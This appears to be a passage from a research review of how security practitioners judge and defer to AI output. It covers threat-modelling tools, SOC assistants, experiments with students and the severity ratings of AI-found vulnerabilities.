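The experts agreed much less when asked directly about each threat. They judged 85 of the 246 threats (35%) to be false positives, defined on the form as not an actual threat or not possible. They also rated how far they agreed that each threat was realistic.

| | Rated realistic | Neutral | Rated unrealistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged a false positive | 16 | 3 | 66 | 85 |
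| Judged not a false positive | 126 | 28 | 7 | 161 |
| Total | 142 | 31 | 73 | 246 |

The 35% applies to GPT-4-Turbo with the bank's prompts of early 2025 and can't be used to predict how current tools perform. Error rates can differ even between versions of a model with the same name. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues ran three versions of GPT-4 on the same hate-speech test and got accuracies between 77% and 89%.

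Crossman and colleagues call the results promising for a first version that relies on prompts alone, and there are good reasons to agree. An expert who rejects a third of the list is not approving everything. The ratings also seem to have followed the quality of the output. Six of the eight experts reported that the threats for their system were realistic. The researchers found that the main exception involved a platform rather than a single application, which was not quite what they had designed Auspex for.

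The rejections are evidence against the idea that the experts were too trusting or too tired to check anything. They are weaker evidence that the experts checked the labels, because an expert had to answer "no" to the false-positive question to accept a threat but could accept a label without doing anything.

At least 50 of the 85 rejected threats came from the seven systems whose labels nobody changed, so the experts left labels in place even on threats they considered false. This is sensible, since there is little point in correcting the label on a non-existent threat, but the Hamming loss counts all those labels as correct.

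The experts may have been consistent in calling 16 threats both false and realistic. Theft of an unencrypted backup, for example, is realistic in general but a false positive at a bank that encrypts all its backups. Some of the answers may instead have been careless. None of the 16 threats received the top rating for realism, which suggests that the experts had some reservations.

The choice of question affects the result. Experts judged 126 threats, 51% of the list, to be realistic and not false positives. If they had been asked only about realism, the result would have been 142, or 58%.

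The experts were happier with the tool as a whole. They agreed that it described threats clearly, and mostly agreed that it improved threat modelling "when used in conjunction with human expertise". Both answers are consistent with a false-positive rate of 35%. A false threat can be clearly written, and a tool that supplies twenty usable threats in minutes saves time even if the expert must discard ten others. Because the second statement includes human expertise, agreeing with it also partly expresses confidence that a reviewer will catch the errors.

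Crossman and colleagues wanted to learn whether threat modellers would find Auspex valuable, a question they say was missing from the earlier papers they reviewed. Satisfaction ratings are reasonable evidence on that question, although these came from volunteers who worked for the same bank as the developers. The ratings are weak evidence that any particular threat is sound.

### Attack trees at Huawei

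In *SynAT*, a study at the Chinese technology company Huawei, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners for a decision with practical consequences. The researchers built a tool that turns discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, into attack trees. OpenAI's GPT-3, already a very old model when the paper appeared, picks out the sentences that probably describe an attack. A smaller model extracts the steps and the relations between them, and fixed rules assemble these into a tree.

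The researchers produced 121 trees from recent posts. Three Huawei security practitioners, each with more than ten years' experience, decided which ones to add to the company's database of 241. They accepted 102, or 84%. Of the 19 they declined, 13 duplicated trees already in the database and 6 were hard to understand. The paper does not report that they declined any for being technically wrong.

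The practitioners did do some checking. To find 13 duplicates, they must have compared the trees with the database or known it well. One of them read a tree about format-string attacks, in which hostile text makes a program's printing function misbehave, and realised that his own code had the same weakness.

Still, it would be surprising if all 121 trees were technically correct. In tests on hand-labelled posts, about 81% of the attack details that SynAT extracted matched the labels. Trees in that test set averaged just under three steps, so if each step had only one detail and errors fell at random, about 45% of trees would contain at least one mismatch. The true share of faulty trees is unlikely to be zero, but it could be much lower than 45% because errors may cluster in a few trees and a mismatch can be as minor as an extra word.

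The practitioners may have noticed errors and accepted the trees anyway, because they were deciding what would be useful in a database, and a tree with one clumsy step can still be useful. They also graded the trees from 1 to 5 for accuracy and adequacy. SynAT's trees averaged 3.8, compared with 3.5 for GPT-3 alone and 2.4 for an older method. An average of 3.8 means that at least 30% of the grades were below 5, yet the practitioners declined only 16% of the trees, so the acceptance rate does not reflect all their reservations.

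Some of the six trees that were hard to understand may also contain technical errors, since a reader who can't follow a tree can't tell whether it is wrong. The researchers sorted the declined trees into the two groups themselves after inspecting them, so they could have counted a reviewer's doubts about a confusing tree as "low readability".

The remaining possibility is that the practitioners missed errors because the trees looked plausible. The paper gives no way to rule this out, and its account of the review is inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues write in one place that they sent the trees by internal email and had no other communication with the practitioners, to avoid influencing them. In their discussion of validity, they write that they held a training course and thoroughly discussed SynAT and the trees with all the practitioners, to make the judgements less subjective. The course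 may have belonged to a different stage. If it came before the decisions, it could have taught the practitioners what errors to look for or led them to see the trees as the developers did.

Better evidence for SynAT comes from a task with a checkable result. Huawei practitioners designed fixes for 37 unpatched vulnerabilities in open-source programs, and the researchers counted a vulnerability as fixed if any of ten candidate fixes worked. Without any trees, the practitioners fixed 24. With Huawei's own trees they fixed 28, and with SynAT's trees as well they fixed all 37. The researchers checked the fixes with vulnerability scanners and by hand, so this result depends much less on opinions of the trees. But the practitioners appear to have worked on the same 37 vulnerabilities each time, so they would probably have improved on a third attempt even without new trees.

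### Ratings and acceptance rates in other evaluations

Practitioner approval is one way to evaluate these tools, but probably not the most common. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, says that most evaluations use precision (the share of the threats a tool reports that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct threats that the tool finds). The paper asks whether threats that score well are useful, and proposes that a useful description should identify the design flaw and a remedy, explain why the threat matters, and fit the system in question.

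One of their examples shows how a reviewer could have good reasons to agree with a bad entry. STRIDE-GPT, an open-source threat-modelling tool, analysed a login system based on facial recognition and listed an instruction to log all successful and failed login attempts as a threat. The instruction is a countermeasure, not a threat, but an expert might well approve it after reading it carefully because it is sound advice.

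*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) uses acceptance rates to compare models, which makes the rates easier to interpret. Three security analysts accepted or rejected AI output at four stages of threat hunting, the search for attackers who may already be inside a network. The stages ran from identifying the attacker to recommending a response. Stronger general-purpose models consistently had higher acceptance rates than smaller or specialised ones.

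If the analysts had accepted everything, all the models would have scored the same, so the differences in score are informative, though they could reflect better analysis, better writing or both. A lenient analyst could raise every model's score without changing the ranking, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

Ratings are more convincing when they can be compared with something independent. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners rated three methods of finding threats in systems that contain generative AI. The study did not examine whether practitioners approve of AI-written drafts. All three methods got their lowest ratings for socio-technical threats, which arise from the way people and software work together.

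The researchers had separately compared the methods' results with a list of AI risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. No method had found a threat in the most closely related category, "excessive agency", which covers AI systems with more freedom to act than they need. The comparison thus pointed to the same gap as the practitioners' ratings.

Expert approval can also enter an evaluation earlier, through the answer key. Crossman and colleagues describe a 2024 project called ThreatModeling-LLM, in which a language model wrote countermeasures for threats to 50 banking systems and matched them to codes from an American government catalogue of security controls. Experts then authenticated the results. The researchers used 40 systems to train their models and the other 10 to test them. If the experts let a wrong countermeasure through, the test would reward a model for repeating the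 mistake, and a reader who saw only the final score would not know that it depended on expert approval.

Newer tools also collect approvals as they run. *ThreatForest* describes a review step in which the user considers whether each threat makes sense, has the right priority or is a false positive, and whether anything is missing. The Auspex evaluation did not cover omissions. The step ends when the user enters "proceed", which they can do without reading the list, but the paper counts such reviews as high-quality input for evaluation.

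### How often evaluations discuss deference

The SOC staff interviewed by Thurner and colleagues put over-reliance at the top of their list of risks, but the evaluations of Auspex and SynAT do not discuss it. The Auspex paper has no section on threats to validity, where researchers usually set out what could make their conclusions wrong. Jiang and colleagues include one and acknowledge that they cannot guarantee fair judgements from the practitioners, but their concern is subjectivity rather than over-reliance, and they address it with the training course.

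Nobody appears to have counted how often evaluations of threat-modelling tools mention deference. The closest evidence comes from two reviews of neighbouring fields. In one, Evertz and colleagues checked 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 for nine common pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained.

None of the nine pitfalls concerns people deferring to a model, so the 15.7% indicates how candid the papers are in general, not how often they mention deference. The closest pitfall is using labels written by a language model without further validation. By that definition, researchers could avoid the pitfall by having an expert look over the labels, as the Auspex researchers did.

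In *The Hidden Methodological Layer*, Gomes, Palomba and colleagues (2026) looked at software-engineering researchers who used language models in their own work, for instance to classify data. They found 69 such tasks across 50 studies, and the researchers had reported at least one threat to validity from the model for 30 of these tasks. The researchers reported such a threat for 22 of the 42 tasks in which the model did most of the work, but for only 3 of the 13 in which it assisted a person who remained responsible for the task.

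These numbers are small, but their direction matters because deference can only occur when a person is involved. Gomes and colleagues suggest that researchers may worry less about a model when a human oversees it, but warn that its suggestions can still influence the human's decisions. They compiled their list of threats from what the studies had reported. It includes wrong labels, unstable prompts and biased AI judges, but has no category for people who accept a model's output too readily.

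## Experiments and field studies with security staff

In the evaluations of Auspex and SynAT, practitioners judged the tools. Fewer studies have examined the practitioners themselves. In an experiment, researchers know the right answers in advance and can count how often people are wrong. In a working SOC, they can record what analysts did with the AI's output, but usually can't tell whether the analysts were right. Interviews and forum posts record what people say about their habits, and people who believe they check everything may be mistaken.

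### Students judging realistic and bogus threats

The bogus GitHub threat comes from a pilot experiment that Mbaka and Tuma ran with 41 master's students in computer science. After four and a half hours of training, each student read descriptions of two routine tasks: updating a code repository on GitHub and launching an application on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Each task came with ten threats, half of them bogus, and the students had to select the realistic ones.

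The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups. One group worked from the descriptions alone. Another also had a data flow diagram, which shows the parts of a system and the data that passes between them. A third had ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model, and the fourth had both the diagram and ChatGPT. Students with ChatGPT received the text of each threat to paste in, but wrote their own requests for help.

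| Help given | Realistic threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | All threats accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 10.5 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 15.5 |

The students with ChatGPT accepted more threats, both realistic and bogus. Those with ChatGPT alone accepted an average of two more realistic threats and 1.6 more bogus ones than students who had no help. They got 14.7 of the 20 verdicts right, compared with 14.3 for students without help. Students with both ChatGPT and the diagram got only 10.7 right, little better than guessing. Signal detection theory is needed to work out how far ChatGPT improved the students' judgement and how far it just made them readier to accept threats.

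All 21 students who had ChatGPT took the first advice it gave. This looks like deference, which is plausible given their background. Ten were new to security, nine had attended some lectures, and only two had hands-on experience. But they didn't necessarily think highly of the advice. Only 10 of the 21 agreed that ChatGPT was useful for the GitHub threats, and 14 agreed that it was useful for the Kubernetes threats.

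The recordings behind the finding about first advice may be incomplete. Mbaka and Tuma describe recording the conversations for threats that a student selected as realistic, so they might have missed cases where a student read ChatGPT's advice, disagreed and left the threat out.

The form may also have affected the results. Students had to write a short justification for each threat they selected but not for those they left out, which should have discouraged them from accepting threats. However, ChatGPT could supply a justification along with its advice, so accepting a threat may have taken much less work for students who had it than for those who didn't.

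Students with ChatGPT accepted many more bogus threats when they also had a diagram, which is odd because the diagram should have made little difference if they all simply followed ChatGPT. The groups had only about ten students each, so the gap may be due to chance or to differences in how ChatGPT answered. A later experiment, *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also gives little reason to think that diagrams affect these judgements much. It had 98 students in two countries judge a mixture of real and fabricated threats. The data flow diagram made no significant difference to how well students did when they also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of the steps.

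That experiment tested diagrams rather than AI advice, and its participants were again students. Mbaka and Tuma had designed their pilot to prepare for an experiment with practitioners, whom they planned to recruit online and screen for technical knowledge. The pilot shows how novices use ChatGPT-3.5, but a specialist who knows GitHub's protection rules could reject the bogus threat at once, whatever the AI advised.

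### Phishing emails, network traffic and exam-style questions

In two other experiments, people could consult an AI model while they worked on security problems with known answers. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported on 58 participants. Thirty-four, including computer scientists, administrators and people from the humanities, judged whether emails were phishing (fraudulent messages that try to get the reader to click a link or reveal a password). The other 24 judged whether samples of network traffic showed an intrusion. They were studying or researching cybersecurity, but none was a professional analyst or had practised intrusion detection.

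One group of participants judged three emails alone and three with an assistant built on Meta's Llama2-7B. Another judged two traffic samples alone and two with GPT-4. Both models are now old. With the assistant, the email group caught 94% of the phishing emails, compared with 91% alone, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. With GPT-4, the traffic group caught 75% of the intrusions, compared with 59% alone. The traffic group always worked alone first, so practice may explain part of its larger gain.

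Tariq and colleagues also counted the cases in which the assistant and the participant had disagreed:

| What the participant did | Emails (Llama2-7B) | Network traffic (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped a wrong answer for correct advice | 14 | 14 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice | 8 | 6 |
| Dropped a correct answer for wrong advice | 3 | 5 |

On these counts, people ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, but they also received good advice much more often. In the traffic task, 13% of GPT-4's answers were wrong, and the 24 participants made 48 judgements with its help. If there was roughly one answer per judgement, wrong advice came up only about six times. In five cases, a participant who had been right switched to the wrong answer. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that these participants rarely resisted wrong advice.

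The email group seems to have resisted the model's wrong answers better. About 12 of Llama2's 138 answers were wrong, and participants gave up a correct answer only three times. The comparison is rough because people could ask several questions about one email. A difference is plausible, though, because far more people have practice spotting suspicious emails than reading network traffic.

Participants in the two tasks also asked for different things. Almost half of the questions about emails asked for a verdict, while only one person in the traffic task asked for a simple one. Most of the others asked for analysis, such as whether any values were unusual. Asking for analysis looks more like independent thinking, but it didn't protect them much, perhaps because they couldn't judge the analysis any better than a verdict.

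In the email task, the odds that a participant followed the advice were about five times higher when the assistant, Llama2, sounded definite. This fits the suspicion that people mistake confidence for competence. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign the assistant's tone. Llama2 may have sounded most confident about the most obvious emails, which people would have judged the same way without its advice.

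Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared two focus groups of master's students with backgrounds in cybersecurity. Eleven students worked without AI, and ten could use any language model. The six tasks ranged from easy to hard and covered topics from Security+, an entry-level professional exam.

The students with AI did better on the easy tasks. For example, 88% of them recognised that one email was legitimate, compared with 18% of the unaided students. Results on the hard tasks were mixed. When matching defences to threats, the students with AI often assigned redundancy (keeping spare systems or copies) to stealthy long-term intrusions and attacks on unknown flaws, although it offers little protection against either. On the last question, several of them chose an automated response or decoy systems when the right answer was sharing threat information with other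 organisations.

Pekaric and colleagues suspect that the AI misled these students, and they mention automation bias as a concern. Their guess is reasonable, but they don't report what the models advised on those questions, and some students chose not to use AI for some of the tasks. So a wrong answer could have come from the model, from the student, or from a misreading of good advice.

The students' open-ended answers are relevant to errors of omission. Students with AI gave much broader answers overall. On password security, for example, 90% of them suggested a second proof of identity at login. But some ideas came only from the unaided group, such as fingerprint login and a separate network zone for the mail server. The AI's list may have narrowed the range of ideas that the aided students considered, although in groups this small, a few knowledgeable students could also account for the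 difference.

The researchers also found that students who rated themselves as more resilient to stress got more answers right. The correlation was very strong (0.86) in the group with AI. But it comes from ten people whose resilience scores hardly differed, so it is a poor basis for deciding which staff can safely use AI.

The three experiments involved about 120 people in all, and none set out to recruit working security analysts. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that did, in which Kramer and colleagues had 18 analysts work with AI-written summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries written by the AI alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors, while working with the AI saved the analysts effort and could make the summaries more readable. The description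 doesn't include how many of the flaws the analysts approved, which is the number needed to measure deference. There is therefore very little measured evidence on deference among experienced security staff, and the error rates above are not a substitute for it.

### What security staff say about their own checking

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and specialists who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses. All had used language models. They ranked over-reliance first among the risks, mainly because it could let a real attack through. A few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output.

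The researchers warn that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check, even with a promise of anonymity. Few people in a profession built on suspicion want to admit that they skip checks. The true number among the 25 is therefore more likely to be higher than "a few" than lower. The participants explained over-reliance by seven human factors:

| Factor | What the practitioners meant |
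|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about a subject trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, people drift into accepting output uncritically |
| Time pressure | A heavy workload makes the model's answer a tempting shortcut |
| Burnout and fatigue | Tired people have less energy for critical evaluation |
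| Presentation bias | A model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer |
| Identification | People feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI |

Several of these explanations match those psychologists have proposed for automation bias. The match is weak confirmation at best, because people can't easily observe why they failed to check something, and security staff may have picked up the same explanations from articles or training.

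The interviews are more useful as evidence of how work is organised. Some practitioners argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought models were most helpful to junior staff. If both are right, the staff whom models help most can't reliably spot their errors. One engineer's SOC had given its juniors a chatbot that searches the team's knowledge base. He was pleased that they now asked it instead of their senior colleagues, who had more time for other work. But this also means that senior colleagues don't see the chatbot's answers and so can't notice when one is wrong.

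A majority also wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. This should mean fewer missed attacks, but it also gives analysts more alerts to dismiss. The same practitioners blamed heavy workloads and fatigue for uncritical acceptance, so a model tuned this way could make analysts less likely to check each alert properly.

The practitioners in these interviews were answering researchers' questions about AI risks, whereas *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined unprompted comments. The study covered 892 posts about AI in security operations, written on three Reddit forums between December 2022 and September 2025. The posters were often sceptical. Of the posts that expressed an opinion on reliability, 55 were negative and 3 positive. Of those that expressed an opinion on letting AI act without supervision,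 41 were negative and 6 positive.

Ten of the 892 posts contained complaints about the work of checking. One poster's company had replaced its existing automation with a tool based on a language model, and the team now spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the tool as handling incidents. Another poster had used AI to write text-matching patterns for firewall rules, had to verify and correct them, and wasn't sure the AI had saved any time. People who complain about this work have probably done some of it, so the posts are modest evidence that checking takes place, but they give little indication of how common it is.

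People used AI despite their scepticism. Nath and colleagues sorted posts about adoption by whether the writer was using AI, considering it or avoiding it. Users wrote 27% of these posts in the eleven months to September 2024 and 58% in the next eleven. They used it most often for scripts, database queries and reports. An analyst can check a script by running it, so the choice of tasks may be a sensible precaution. Only 6% of the posts describing active use were about threat analysis in the researchers' narrower sense, which includes threat modelling and vulnerability assessment.

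Security staff who distrust AI in general can still approve its individual analyses quickly. One self-described senior analyst said his team trusts AI but verifies its output, and that AI had cut the average time to sort an alert from about 45 minutes to under two. If that time includes the verification, the checks can't be very thorough. Another poster's team had AI assess noisy, low-impact alerts and pass on only the unusual ones. Such a team is unlikely to notice a real attack that the AI classes as routine.

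Nath and colleagues couldn't verify the posters' jobs, and they note that Reddit users tend to be more engaged with new technology than practitioners in general. The posts show that distrust of AI is widespread on these forums, but they can't show whether the sceptics who wrote them catch more errors. Attitude may matter, since sceptical workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment let fewer wrong figures through.

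### What analysts ask an AI

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined analysts' use of GPT-4 through logs, which don't depend on how people see themselves. Several of the researchers also worked on the phishing experiment. As Thurner and colleagues summarise the study, the logs held 3,090 queries from 45 analysts in one SOC over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help making sense of something, and seldom handed over high-stakes decisions. Almost a third of the queries were about what a command does.

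This looks like restrained use, and the low volume of about seven queries per analyst per month supports that. Some analysts surely asked far more than others, but a team that consults a model this rarely isn't delegating its alerts to it.

However, an analyst can keep the decision and still defer to GPT-4 on the facts behind it. Suppose an analyst finds an unfamiliar command on a server and asks what it does, and GPT-4 wrongly replies that it is ordinary maintenance. The analyst then closes the alert based on an explanation nobody tested. In the log, the query would appear as a request for help understanding a command and would count as sense-making.

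These logs also date from when analysts had to question a chatbot themselves. Newer tools investigate an alert and write the report before analysts have formed a view, which gives them more opportunity to defer.

### Checking inside a working SOC

To see what people do with AI output, Hahn and colleagues placed two doctoral students in the SOC of a multinational company for six months in 2025. The students joined the work by video call and built AI tools with the staff. One tool wrote database queries, one drafted explanations of how incidents had happened, and one tracked devices that had stopped reporting to the security system. Eighteen people took part, including the company's security chief.

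The analysts treated the AI's output as provisional. Hahn and colleagues report that the analysts asked whether they could quickly inspect a result and compare it with what they already knew, whether the tool answered similar questions consistently, and whether it saved more work than it created. They noticed, for instance, that an early version of the query tool filled in generic or invented values, and the researchers changed it to let analysts supply the relevant logs.

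Of the analysts' grounds for trust, only the comparison with existing knowledge tests whether a particular output is right. A stable tool can give the same wrong answer every time, and a convenient tool may save work because nobody checks it. Analysts who trust a tool because it is stable and convenient are judging the tool in general, and then have less reason to examine the next draft. The check against existing knowledge is weakest for beginners. One new recruit said he started his investigations with the incident tool to learn how to approach them. He may well have learned faster this way, but he had no view of his own to compare with the draft.

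The study is valuable because its participants were professionals in a commercial SOC. But Hahn and colleagues studied adoption and didn't count how many errors the analysts caught or missed.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a count. Two researchers worked as first-tier analysts in a university SOC over a 14-month study. They built an assistant that looks up the evidence for an alert and drafts the closing report, with a verdict and a recommended action. It ran on the SOC's own hardware, mostly with GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small open model. Other analysts could use it from late April 2026, and the researchers compared its drafts with the reports that six of these analysts filed on 108 alerts.

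In the first four weeks, the analysts used the assistant on only three alerts. It described the results of its lookups in text, and although the text was accurate, the analysts couldn't tell whether the model had made it up. One insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each source page, which the model couldn't fabricate. Over the next nine weeks, the analysts used the assistant on 105 alerts.

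The analysts' early reluctance is good evidence against blind trust, but their later enthusiasm is harder to interpret. The researchers' explanation is that a screenshot lets an analyst confirm a fact in seconds. However, managers also expect screenshots in reports, so an analyst might have attached one without studying it. The analysts added their own screenshots on 51 alerts, so they had gathered at least some evidence themselves in nearly half the cases.

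A genuine screenshot may not support the conclusion drawn from it. In the assistant's clearest mistake, an alert's background notes included the digital fingerprint of a piece of malware as an example. The assistant looked up the fingerprint, correctly found that it belonged to malware, and reported the malware as though it were on the university's computer. Nothing connected the malware with that computer, and the analyst closed the alert as harmless.

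The analysts treated the assistant's text and its conclusions differently. They reused at least part of the draft text in 98 of the 108 reports, or 91%. They kept the verdict in 72 (67%) and the recommendation in 74 (69%). Someone who measured only the reuse of text would have overestimated how far the analysts agreed with the assistant. The verdicts can be worked out in full from the published counts:

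| Assistant's verdict | Closed as harmless | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

The analysts didn't accept everything the assistant produced, and some of their changes rested on information it didn't have. Of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed as harmless, 15 involved a service for reaching a private computer from the internet. These services look suspicious in many organisations, but university students often run them on their own devices.

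However, almost all the changes went in the same direction. The analysts lowered the assistant's verdict 34 times and raised it twice. They often deleted a recommended action but never added one. The lower verdicts may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless and the assistant was cautious, but lower verdicts also mean less work for the analyst. Without an independent verdict on each alert, it is impossible to tell from the records whether analysts were correcting the assistant or trying to finish sooner.

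The top row of the table is the most worrying. The analyst agreed all 38 times the assistant called an alert harmless. All 38 verdicts may have been right, but if the assistant overlooked an attack, it would most likely be among these alerts, which also give an analyst the least reason to look further. The SOC staff interviewed by Thurner and colleagues feared this sort of error.

Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern about over-trust. They point to the changes analysts made and to a case in which the assistant named a suspicious web address that appeared nowhere in the evidence. An analyst asked where the address had come from, which revealed that the assistant had made it up. That question was a real check that could have led to rejection, but such questions were unusual. On 91 of the 108 alerts, the analyst sent the assistant no message after the opening request.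 The analysts may still have read those drafts, but the researchers didn't have anyone else redo the alerts, so an error that fooled the analyst could easily have escaped them too.

Towards the end, one analyst said he no longer worked on alerts without the assistant, and another found the tool hard to criticise. The first also said it freed him from routine steps and gave him time to look more deeply. More practice with the tool may help analysts ask better questions but also weaken their habit of checking, and a few months is too short to show which effect is stronger.

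These analysts may have been more careful than others would be. The SOC was staffed mainly by students, but its managers gave the assistant only to analysts with at least six months' experience, to reduce the chance that they would miss its errors. Using it was voluntary, and analysts did so at their own risk because the SOC had not officially approved it. With an approved tool, an analyst who accepted a bad draft could say that he had followed the procedure. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that trust might change if management formally approved the assistant.

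## Severity ratings of AI-found vulnerabilities: three kinds of reviewer compared

Nobody else rechecked the alerts that the university SOC's analysts had judged, but some vulnerability reports are judged by more than one party. When an AI finds a flaw in open-source software, a security firm may check the report, and the software's maintainers then decide how serious the flaw is. If both rate the same flaw, the maintainers' rating can serve as a check on the firm's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run a programme of this kind in 2026 and publishes many of the ratings.

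### From Claude's report to the maintainer's verdict

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, a Claude model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, searched for vulnerabilities. The model gets a program and its source code in an isolated environment. It reads the code for possible flaws and runs the program to test each one. If it finds a flaw, it writes a report with steps to reproduce the flaw. A second copy of the model then reads the report and filters out bugs that are real but trivial.

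Claude also rates the severity of each finding. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), this rating goes on the report before anyone outside the company reviews it. One of six security firms then reproduces the flaw, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. The maintainer may publish a third rating, usually in a security advisory.

Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November 2026, which cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

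| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm judged it valid | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Maintainers received it after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers received it directly from Anthropic | 3,225 |
| The maintainer released a fix | 629 |

The firms have reviewed about one candidate in six. They did not review 63% of the reports that reached maintainers, some of whom ask for unchecked findings. Anthropic warns that the reports sent directly to maintainers may contain false positives.

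The 94.2% includes real bugs that somebody had already reported, and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because, for example, the affected code is hard to reach. It also can't be applied to the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look severe, so the firms don't review a random sample.

### How often the ratings matched

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports and came within one level in 98%. They used this as evidence about findings that nobody had reviewed, writing that if the same agreement held for those, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

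How far the agreement supports that depends on whether the contractors could see Claude's rating, which Carlini and colleagues don't say. The rating was on the report before outside review, so the contractors may well have seen it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published a month later, says that reviewers "re-assess" severity, which also suggests that they started from an existing rating. If the contractors saw Claude's rating, anchoring or deference could explain part of the 89% agreement.

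The May figures are quite different. By then reviewers, nearly all of them from the six firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 of these valid (90.6%) but confirmed only 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%). They therefore did not confirm the severity ratings of 493 valid findings, or 31% of the valid ones. If the reviewers had been approving whatever they received, they would have confirmed those ratings too.

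The gap between April and May is wider than it looks, because the April test was stricter. A contractor who lowered a rating from critical to high counted as disagreeing in April, but the same change would not have lowered the May figure. The 198 reports may have been unusually good, since Anthropic sent its most severe findings for review first.

By November the Anthropic dashboard compared Claude's ratings with the firms' on 1,868 findings:

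| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The firms' ratings match Claude's exactly for 88.0% of the findings, almost the same as in April. Some matches would occur by chance because Claude rated 60% of the findings high, and a chance-corrected measure of agreement would account for this. The firms agreed with 96% of Claude's high ratings but only 56% of its critical ones. They lowered Claude's rating 169 times and raised it 56 times.

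The table also seems to leave out many disagreements. It has only 57 findings that Claude rated high or critical and a firm rated medium or low. By May, there were 493 valid findings that reviewers had not confirmed as high or critical. Even if some of those were still waiting for a rating, most of the downgrades must be missing from the November table. Better models since May can't explain the gap, because the table would still include the earlier disagreements.

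The likely explanation is how findings get into the table. The table covers firm-reviewed findings on Anthropic's public ledger, which shows severity ratings only after the maintainer has received the report. Anthropic gives priority to reporting severe flaws, so a finding that a firm has downgraded to medium will often still be unreported, and its rating will be missing from the table. The 88% agreement rate therefore comes mostly from findings that stayed severe after review, and it probably overstates how often the firms agree with Claude in general.

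Echo, a company that sells software supply-chain security, studied what happened after that stage, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. It compared Mythos Preview's ratings with the final ratings from maintainers and independent scoring for 27 findings that had CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. Fourteen of the final ratings differed from the model's, 13 of them lower, and only one of the eight findings the model rated critical stayed critical.

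### What the model did not know about Temporal and MinIO

One of the overturned critical ratings was for a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs companies' multi-step jobs and keeps different users' jobs in separate namespaces. The server checked a namespace's ID but not its name, then used the name to carry out commands, so a user in one namespace could reset or delete jobs in another.

Temporal gave the flaw a low score, 2.3 out of 10, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). This standard method calculates a score from separate choices, such as how much access an attacker needs and how much damage an attack does. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker needs an account that can make changes in some namespace and must know or guess the identifiers of the victim's jobs. The attack also works only if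 the server's internal components have authority across namespaces. The full record at GCVE (2026) shows that Temporal also scored the damage as limited, with no loss of confidential data.

The maintainer's low severity rating is open to dispute. The flaw also affected Temporal's own cloud service when the attacker's and the victim's namespaces were on the same part of it. A customer whose jobs an attacker could delete might consider the flaw more severe.

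MinIO, a system for storing files across many machines, had a flaw that let an attacker read files outside the storage folders. Claude rated it critical, the security firm high and the maintainer medium, according to a copy of Anthropic's entry on the search site Vulners. NVD's *CVE-2026-42600 Detail* explains much of the drop. The attacker must already have had the root token, which gives full authority over the storage cluster, and could read files but not change them.

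How much an attacker can read depends on the installation. GitLab notes that if MinIO runs with full administrator rights inside its container, which used to be the default, the attacker could reach password files and other secrets on the host machine. The official score is 6.9, just below the CVSS threshold of 7.0 for high severity, so the firm and the maintainer may have disagreed less than their labels suggest.

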